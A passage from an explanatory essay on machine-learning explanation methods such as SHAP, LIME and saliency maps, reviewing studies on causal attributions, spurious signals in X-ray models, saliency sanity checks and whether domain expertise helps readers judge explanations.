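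Whether the season should get any credit depends on how season and temperature are causally related. Winter makes days colder, so it is reasonable to say that the season influenced the prediction through the temperature. Heskes and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores the temperature. Filling in values from similar days would still give the temperature some credit, because warm days tend to fall in summer, even though the temperature does not change the season.

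Their causal Shapley values separate the two cases by changing how the method calculates the value of a group of known features *S*:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, and "do" means that somebody sets the features to these values rather than observing them. Setting the season changes the expected temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season. Under this rule, the bicycle example keeps the attributions in the second row, and the temperature gets zero attribution in the hotel example.

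The correlation between season and temperature can be identical in both examples, so the software cannot identify the cause from the correlation alone, and a person has to specify it. Most adults can do this for the seasons. Heskes and colleagues also discuss a case that requires medical knowledge, the link between obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The two conditions may worsen each other, or a genetic predisposition may cause both. The attributions depend on which account is assumed, and experts may not agree on which is right.

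### Assuming a causal order

The third row of the table comes from asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced. The method considers only feature orders that reveal known causes before their effects. They applied it to a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including education and marital status.

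Sex had a fairly small attribution under the ordinary method and the largest under the new method. It adds little once the model includes a person's marital status, occupation and working hours, but it predicts a good deal without them, partly because it predicts those features too. "The model hardly relies on sex directly" and "sex is the most important feature" can therefore both be true of the same model. Someone checking for discrimination has to decide which matters, and neither explains why the men and women in the census had different incomes.

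*shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both causal and asymmetric Shapley values, requires users to specify at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, they must also state which groups of features have a hidden common cause. A wrong answer can change the explanation considerably. Heskes and colleagues give an example with two equally important features, each with an attribution of one quarter. Assuming that one feature comes first changes its asymmetric value to zero and the other's to one half, even if the first has no effect on the second.

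Causal and asymmetric values would not have helped the asthma patients. With only one feature there is nothing to reorder, so both values would also be −4.5 points. Both methods take account of causes in the world, but they still divide up the model's prediction.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider attributions for the outcome itself. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. The reading, in their simplified formula, is

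$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where *C* is the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, *Y* is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and *U* is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes.

After a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the formula gives an average reading of 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so a person with a reading of 137 has about an 81% probability of diabetes. After 100 grams, the averages are 125 and 165, and the probability for the same reading falls below 1%. An accurate model will therefore lower its prediction when the breakfast was larger, and carbohydrates will get negative attributions. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, when it is only another possible explanation for the high reading.

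Martin and Haufe propose treating the other features as if somebody had set them. This breaks the misleading link between breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get no credit. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, and they argue that observations alone cannot generally supply one. In the asthma calculation, it would still give −4.5 points, because the data do not include the treatment.

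### When explanations disagree

The bicycle table contains three conflicting explanations of one prediction, and trusting whatever most methods agree on may not settle such conflicts reliably. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and two other attribution methods with the measured effects of intervening on features inside a neural network. In one part of the experiment, the methods' results correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the measured effects.

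Explanations also differ between models that predict almost equally well. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 datasets so they would know the true effect of each feature. For each dataset, they used SHAP to rank the features in each of ten of the best models, whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. In an extreme case, a feature in a 20-feature dataset ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. On average, a feature's rank varied by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

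SHAP recovered the true effects well on average but did badly on some datasets, sometimes even when the model was accurate. Among the properties of the data, correlated features caused the most trouble, because models can use one in place of another. Wang and colleagues found that the more the ten models agreed on the ranking, the closer SHAP came to the true ranking (a correlation of 0.79), so disagreement between models is a useful warning sign. Agreement was much less informative about whether SHAP had the direction of an effect right (0.33).

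Comparing models would not have exposed the problem with asthma, which was the direction of its association with risk. The rule-based system, the logistic regression and the later additive model all associated asthma with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had too. The models agreed because they had learned from patients who had received the same kind of care. Comparing models can show that the data do not settle how features rank, but someone who knows the hospital has to identify what the data leave out.

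### How often studies make the mistake

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 181 business studies that substantively used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for instance by recommending features with positive SHAP values because they had "positive effects" on the outcome. The share was 16.1% among the 56 studies in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Classifying the studies took some judgement, but the researchers compared their classifications with a language model's and resolved the differences.

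*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an article about medical research, says that people often read important features as causes of disease, but gives no count. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19*, for example, describes a positive SHAP value as meaning that a feature increases risk and a negative one as "a protective or lowering effect". The same description would imply that asthma protected the pneumonia patients.

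Treatments can mislead in the opposite direction too. Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, studied intensive-care patients with an irregular heartbeat. SHAP identified early use of vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, as a predictor of death. Doctors give vasopressors to very sick patients, so the drugs can predict death even while preventing some deaths. Nguyen and Mittal call the predictors "clinically plausible", and they are to a reader who knows why doctors prescribe these drugs. But their introduction also refers to explanations that help clinicians understand "risk drivers", a phrase that can suggest causes.

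Sometimes a feature is part of the outcome's definition. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) defines remission as HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) below 6.5% for at least three months after stopping all glucose-lowering drugs. The "determinants" that SHAP ranked highest include HbA1c and the use of oral diabetes drugs. To the extent that these describe patients at follow-up, they restate the definition of remission. Algeffari and colleagues warn that their design cannot establish causes, but a reader who sees only the title and the ranking could easily miss that warning.

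The same confusion may be possible in much of the research on kidney disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies and found that 122 of them detected or classified disease that patients already had. In such a study, an important feature could easily be an effect of the disease rather than a cause. But only 16 of the 169 studies reported using explanation methods, and the review's main figures do not show how many of those drew causal conclusions.

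Other studies are more careful. *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections* points out that five of its top 20 SHAP features, including the year of the report and whether a physician filed it, reflect how people report drug reactions rather than biological risk. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, warns that the high importance of embryo quality does not show that changing it would change the chance of a birth.

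### Whether the reader is at fault

One could reply that the attributions in these cases are correct and that readers have misused them. Heskes and colleagues attribute a precise version of this view to Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the model. Asthma does not protect anyone, but entering "asthma" causes this model to predict a lower risk. On this view, an explanation of the algorithm should ignore how features affect one another in the world, which means going back to filling in unknown values from the whole dataset.

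This is a good defence of the method, because an attribution that looks wrong to a doctor can be the best evidence that the model is unsafe. In the asthma case, the readable models were useful because they showed exactly what they had learned. If an explanation had shown asthma raising the predicted risk, it would have agreed with medical knowledge but misrepresented the model, and the team might have used the model on patients.

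As with the refused loan, an attribution that is correct about the model still doesn't measure the effect of changing an input. Changing the entry from "asthma" to "no asthma" raises the prediction by 5 points, not the 4.5 attributed to asthma. When features are correlated, people also have to choose between several versions of the attribution, and their choice can depend on what they know about the world.

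Careless readers are not solely to blame for this mistake. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, argue that many users of these explanations need causal information, which the methods often cannot provide. In many of the studies that Wang and colleagues criticise, the researchers misread explanations they had produced themselves. In *Causality in Explainable AI*, CHAI, a British research group working on causality in healthcare, is more optimistic about clinicians, noting that they are used to nuance.

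A reader with enough model knowledge would know not to treat −4.5 points as the effect of asthma, but would not learn from this that asthma is dangerous or that intensive care was hiding the danger. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and then testing them by other methods. In medicine, the most direct test is often unavailable. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. For example, the hospital could not send asthma patients home to test whether the doctors were right about the danger.

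## Faults that explanations hide and wrong explanations that look right

The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma rule because a readable model showed it and it contradicted what they knew. Domain knowledge protects readers less when a model relies on something they would not think to look for. It can also give them false confidence in a wrong explanation that happens to match their expectations.

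### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known example of an explanation exposing a fault comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The snow was a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful link to the task.

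Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction.

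| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations. The fault was also fairly easy to spot. Snow is easy to see, and everybody knows that it is not part of a wolf. Both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to snow as the cue, and 12 students had thought of snow unaided.

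People who know nothing about machine learning can catch faults of this kind too. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another classifier to sort online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It relied partly on author names and words from the posts' headers, so it was right about 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of pages from other websites. A cleaned-up version scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the other pages. Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from both versions and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. Anyone who compared only the test scores would have picked the original.

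Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated readers in another experiment. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that readers would recognise them. That assumption is reasonable when the feature is snow or the header of a post, but readers in a hospital may lack the knowledge to recognise an untrustworthy feature.

### Tags, stripes and blur planted in X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a fault that the user does not already know about. Their example is an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

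The researchers planted the faults themselves so that they would know the right answer. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one version of the hand data, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background. Each signal marked a single class, so a model could learn to predict "pre-puberty" from the tag instead of the bones.

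They then checked that the models had taken the shortcut, using what they call the spurious score. For a signal *c* that marks class *j*, the score is

$$P\bigl(\text{model predicts } j \text{ once } c \text{ is added}\;\big|\;\text{it predicted another class before}\bigr)$$

Suppose a model puts 100 untagged X-rays into the four age groups other than "pre-puberty". If 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The test is simple and needs no explanation method, but only someone who already suspects the tag can run it.

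Three measures compare the saliency maps of the two kinds of model:

| Measure | Map being judged | Compared with | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, image with the signal | An ideal map that marks only the signal | The map exposes the fault to someone who picks the right image |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the signal | Normal model, same image | Nothing looks wrong |
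| False alarm | Normal model, image with the signal | Spurious model, same image | A sound model looks faulty |

The scores come from a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested four methods. Gradient maps show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative values while it traces the gradient back through the network. For hand X-rays and the tag, the results were:

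| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but for blur, known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays. Even a reader who suspected blur would probably not have found it in the maps. False alarms were also common. On tagged images, the normal models' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of a faulty model, so a map can highlight a tag even when the model ignores it.

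Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged images do not reveal the fault, but their figures do not fit this conclusion neatly. Three of the four methods have cause-for-concern scores below 0.4, which is only weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps of the two models did differ. But the engineer has only one model and no fault-free version to compare it with. A map of a hand without a tag cannot highlight a tag, and a slightly unusual pattern over the bones would not lead the engineer to suspect one.

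They also tested a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by collecting example images. A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between normal and spurious models. The method detected the tag and the stripes only when somebody tested for them specifically, and it did not reliably detect the blur even then. A domain expert's list of concepts would therefore have missed the tag, which is not part of the anatomy. Automating the list helped little, because a program that cuts images into segments and proposes them as concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested.

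Explanations of these kinds can confirm a suspicion, but the reader must already have one. To confirm that a model relies on a tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an image that contains the tag and generating an explanation for the class that the tag marks. An engineer who knew to do that would already suspect the tag, and forming that suspicion is the hard part.

### Two hundred people judge a faulty model

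Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 participants the output of a model that identified dog breeds. About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. Only some learned beforehand about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

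| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that knew about the possible signals and also saw concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. A warning without an explanation did not help, because people could not act on it with the predictions alone.

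Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned. That slightly understates the effect of the explanations. Without a warning, people who saw any of the three kinds of explanation rated the spurious model 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. They became more hesitant but did not reject it, and those who saw influential training images were just as hesitant about the normal model. The task was also about dogs, and radiologists might have done better with X-rays, or they might have concentrated on the bones and ignored the tag.

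### Deciding that a signal is spurious

Adebayo and colleagues write that domain expertise ultimately decides whether a signal is spurious. They define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, and no calculation on the model can establish that the connection is missing. For example, software can show that adding a hospital's tag to X-rays changes 90 out of 100 predictions, but someone who knows about X-rays has to judge that the tag has no bearing on a child's bone age.

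The tag is an easy case. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a model for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too badly hurt to leave their beds. The type of scanner would then indicate how badly a patient was hurt, and a model that relied on it might predict well in that hospital but badly in one that assigns scanners differently. Whether this reliance counts as a fault depends on where people will use the model. The best person to ask might be a radiographer who knows which patients get which scanner, rather than a bone specialist.

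Domain knowledge is therefore more reliable for judging a signal than for finding one. A radiologist who learns that a model relies on a tag will see at once that it should not, but years of reading hand X-rays give them no reason to suspect the tag. Experience with how datasets go wrong, which combines knowledge of models with knowledge of how people record data, may better prepare someone to find such signals.

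### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that some explanations do contain evidence of unknown spurious signals. They first criticise the earlier measures, using an ideal heatmap method that marks a planted stripe only when the model relies on it and a useless one that produces pure noise. The cause-for-concern score barely distinguished the two, at 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise.

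Their own score uses a second machine-learning model in place of a human reader. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second model to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 classifiers in each group, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 in each. The score is the share it classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5. The noise scored 0.512. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.823 rather than 1 because a sound model and a faulty one have the same ideal heatmap when the image has no stripe and belongs to a class that the stripe never marked.

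Cardozo and colleagues then tested real methods on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal.

| Method | Scores on the first collection | Scores on the second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

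The program identified the faulty models at least 98% of the time even from heatmaps in the second collection for images that lacked the signal and came from classes the signal had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. Learning a shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the models processed images of the others.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people do not notice the fault, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that the information is often invisible to people. The program was also trained on 70 models with the same fault, whereas the engineer does not know about the tag. An engineer with only one model could not build such a program. X-rays are also much more varied than drawings of shapes, and the scores already differed a good deal between two simple collections.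 Still, if the evidence exists in a form that nobody can see, more medical training will not help readers find it, but better software might.

### Maps that barely change when the model does

Readers can also mistakenly approve a saliency map that has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network learned in training. If the map looks the same afterwards, it cannot have depended on what the network had learned.

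They applied the test to a well-known image classifier, randomising it in 17 steps from the output back towards the input. Gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions. Maps from Guided Backprop, and from Guided Backprop combined with GradCAM, stayed almost the same throughout. These two methods still outlined a bird in an image after the network could no longer recognise birds.

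Integrated Gradients, and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, gave mixed results. The bird remained visible after several steps, although the signs of the individual values had become unrelated to the original ones. A made-up example with four pixels of a white digit on a black background shows how this can happen:

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
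|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The background gets a score of zero whatever the network has learned, because its brightness is zero. A heatmap that shows only the size of the products will therefore trace the digit in both cases, and a reader will conclude that the network relies on the digit.

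In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. They point out that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. They also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, and they warn that people who take such edges for an explanation risk confirmation bias.

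This is why an expert's approval shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. An ornithologist shown a map that outlines the bird will agree that the bird is what matters, but would say the same about the map from the randomised network, so their approval can't be used to distinguish the two. Knowing more about birds would not help, whereas anyone with access to the network could run the randomisation test.

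Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that they depend on the task. In a picture with one central object, a good map and an edge detector will both mark that object. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, the maps picked out the right object, and Guided Backprop passed along with ordinary gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights were randomized, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. The test can't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still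 misrepresent what the model does with them.

In the 2022 X-ray experiment, Guided Backprop was the best method at marking a tag that the model used, and it also had the highest false-alarm score. One would expect both results from a method that tends to outline whatever is visible.

### Data scientists who made sense of nonsense

Readers can also miss a fault that is visible in an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used either SHAP or a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Filling in missing values this way is crude but common.

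Only four of the 11 readers questioned the jump at age 38, and only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three names. On average they found 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence, could not say why, and decided that it made sense. People don't need special training to doubt that incomes jump at 38 and fall again at 39, so these readers had enough domain knowledge but did not use it.

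The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Roughly half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered people's confidence in the model but had no significant effect on how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready. Domain knowledge can supply a reason for almost any pattern, and readers who have found a reason tend to stop looking. Some participants used what they knew about the world to defend what they saw. One who had seen the genuine plots reasoned that widowed people probably earn more because they inherit assets. Another, who had seen the rearranged plots, gave a sensible explanation based on education, marriage and full-time work.

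People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. Those who had static explanation plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as those who had none, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not help either, and this time the researchers found no sign that experience protected people.

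Kaur and colleagues think people settle for the first good-enough answer. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A reader asked how to change one passenger's prediction from survival to death might suggest raising the passenger's age from 37 to 70. Older passengers were less likely to survive, so this sounds right, but it is wrong for this passenger, who was travelling first class.

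Simple rules are open to the same problem. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, note that people who find a rule plausible may have misunderstood it. They compare two rules for predicting that a film will get a good rating. One uses the film's year and language and is right 80% of the time, and the other uses its year and director and is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 films, the first rule might cover 100 and the second only 10. People tend to overrate the second rule because they pay too little attention to sample size, and psychologists trained in statistics do this too. Writing "9 out of 10 films" instead of "90%" reduces such errors.

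### Cardiology staff who recognised their own experience

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype whose model uses seven laboratory values to warn of a sudden worsening of heart failure. The staff saw a single patient's prediction explained in three ways: a SHAP plot, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule based on two of the values.

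Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP plot first, and ten said it agreed with their clinical experience. One cardiologist would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and the plot put it first. Eleven commented favourably on the plot's effect on their trust in the predictions. Nine commented favourably when asked what it conveyed about accuracy, although SHAP values add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. Seven showed some confusion about what the values meant.

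These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians like, which is what Haas and colleagues set out to learn, but they did not test whether the staff could recognise a bad explanation, because the staff never saw one. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years of experience, had reviewed the example for clinical plausibility before the interviews. Using a plausible example was sensible for a study of formats, but it made agreement likely. A trial with deliberately biased diagnostic models is a better test of whether clinicians notice faults.

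Ten of the staff complained that the two-value rule was too simple or added nothing to what they already knew. Several objected to counterfactuals that no doctor could act on, and one cardiologist worried that a suggestion to raise haemoglobin could prompt an inappropriate blood transfusion. The staff used their medical knowledge well to judge what an explanation implied for a patient, but they had no way during the interviews to judge whether it described the model correctly.

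### When agreement counts as evidence

One can reply that agreement between an explanation and established knowledge must count for something. A model that predicts well for new patients has probably learned something real, so a faithful explanation of it should often mention things that doctors recognise. This is right, and a standard rule of probability shows how much the agreement is worth:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{unfaithful})}$$

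Suppose a cardiologist thinks an explanation has a 50% chance of being faithful and expects NT-proBNP to rank first. Assume that a faithful explanation would rank it first 70% of the time.

| How an unfaithful explanation behaves | Chance that it matches | Probability of faithfulness after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the seven values at random | 14% | 83% |
| Tends to favour the value furthest from normal | 60% | 54% |

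The match is fairly strong evidence in the first row but almost none in the second, because there an unfaithful explanation would probably have matched anyway. The edge-like maps are an extreme case of the second row, since they outline the bird whatever the network has learned. If the developers show only examples that doctors already find plausible, every explanation the cardiologist sees will match, so the probability stays at 50%.

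Agreement between an explanation and expert knowledge is therefore stronger evidence when the method has been shown to produce explanations that conflict with that knowledge. The protein features in Simon and Zou's study meet this condition, because they stopped matching known biology once the model's weights were shuffled. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the expert makes a specific prediction before seeing the explanation. An explanation is unlikely to match "NT-proBNP first, then creatinine" by luck, whereas almost any ranking of seven relevant laboratory values will look reasonable in hindsight.

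The model must also have been able to learn something other than the experts' own habits. In the heart-failure prototype, patients counted as having worsened if this was noted in their medical record and they had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. If doctors rely on NT-proBNP to make that diagnosis, a model trained on their decisions will rely on it too. Its explanations could then be perfectly faithful and agree with every cardiologist in the study, even if the doctors were partly wrong to rely on the marker.

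Developers should be especially careful about using agreement to choose between explanation methods, because in the asthma case it would have favoured a false explanation. A better way to choose is to test the methods on models whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used. A method that does well on simple classifiers may still fail on a large neural network, but the test can expose a bad method without relying on anyone's judgement of whether its explanations look right.

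## Experiments comparing readers who know more and less

Tests on simple models can show that an explanation method describes those models correctly, but not that it helps people make better decisions. Researchers test that in experiments with human readers. Most of these experiments recruit only one kind of participant, but some compare people who know a subject with people who don't, or a familiar task with an unfamiliar one.

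### Reoffending and forest cover

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

For each of 32 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. A control group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw one of four kinds of explanation: feature importance (how much each feature matters to the model), feature contribution (how far each feature pushed this prediction, as in the refused loan), similar past cases, or a counterfactual. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it, which means following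 the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

None of the four kinds of explanation improved trust calibration in the forest cover task, according to a summary in Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*. In the reoffending task, two of the four slightly increased appropriate trust. Counterfactuals were apparently not among them, since *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that they did not seem to improve trust calibration in that task either. Feature contribution met more of the three criteria in the reoffending task, while many of the explanations met none in the forest cover task. A longer follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contribution kept its advantage when the model was more complex.

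The results are consistent with the idea that people need to know something about a subject before an attribution is useful to them, but they don't establish it. The 83% felt that they knew more, but people can feel sure about crime and be wrong. Their unaided first answers would be a better measure of what they knew. The two tasks also used different data and different models, so something other than knowledge may have made the explanations of reoffending more useful.

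Familiarity with the subject was not enough in Ahn and colleagues' own experiments. They chose a subject that participants could relate to, speed dating, and asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another how likely each couple was to want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, in some groups with a SHAP or LIME chart, and could revise their own. The researchers measured trust as

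$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first answer}-\text{final answer}}{\text{first answer}-\text{AI's answer}}$$

The score measures how far people move towards the AI's estimate, so someone who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing an estimate of 80% scores 0.5. The charts had no robust effect on this score. Telling people after each case what the couple had decided raised it in both experiments, but neither the charts nor the feedback improved accuracy much. These results do not contradict Wang and Yin's, because the score does not measure whether people moved towards the AI when it was right.

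### Digits, birds and butterflies

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, came closer to varying only what people knew. They showed 96 participants example images as explanations of how a neural network had classified handwritten digits, which were either familiar or from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants' response times and their judgements of whether the network was correct and whether the explanation helped differed greatly between the two scripts.

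The readers here do differ in knowledge, because people who read 3s and 8s every day are experts on them. But they can also see at once that the network has misclassified a 3 as an 8. If they judge its errors better, the explanation may not have helped them at all.

Bird identification is harder, and people's skill at it varies widely. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), participants tried to find the gallery picture that showed the same kind of bird as a given photograph, and were sorted into three groups by score. Those who chose wrongly then saw the parts of the image where an AI's attention was strongest, and tried again. The three groups corrected 52.6%, 52.9% and 54.9% of their mistakes, so measured knowledge made almost no difference to the correction rate. However, high scorers had fewer mistakes to correct, presumably on harder birds, so similar correction rates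 could hide greater skill.

In a study using pictures of birds, 136 people were given an AI assistant whose explanations sometimes deliberately did not match the bird shown. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises the study and reports that these wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts.

This looks like good evidence that domain knowledge protects readers, but accuracy alone can't show whether birders read the explanation better. If an explanation mentions a pale supercilium, a birder knows to look for a stripe above the eye and will notice if it is missing, while a beginner doesn't know where to look. The birder could also be just as accurate by recognising the bird and ignoring the explanation.

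A wrong explanation may lead readers who start with little knowledge to make later mistakes as well as an immediate one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also describes a study in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Wrong explanations made them less accurate while they worked with the AI, and worse at the task when they later did it alone.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) tested what makes readers trust an explanation, using the task of telling male from female monarch butterflies. It created its own groups of laypeople and experts, and kept only the experts who had classified all four examples correctly by themselves. Experts' trust correlated with how well an explanation agreed with what they knew. Laypeople's trust tended to correlate with how faithful the explanation was to the model, although not all of the laypeople's results were statistically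 significant. A medical version of the task gave similar results.

If this holds more widely, experts are easier to fool than non-experts with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Expertise created for an experiment covers only butterflies, which is an advantage over recruiting professionals, who bring many other skills. However, it is much shallower than the expertise of somebody who has studied butterflies for years.

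### Exam problems that people could or could not solve

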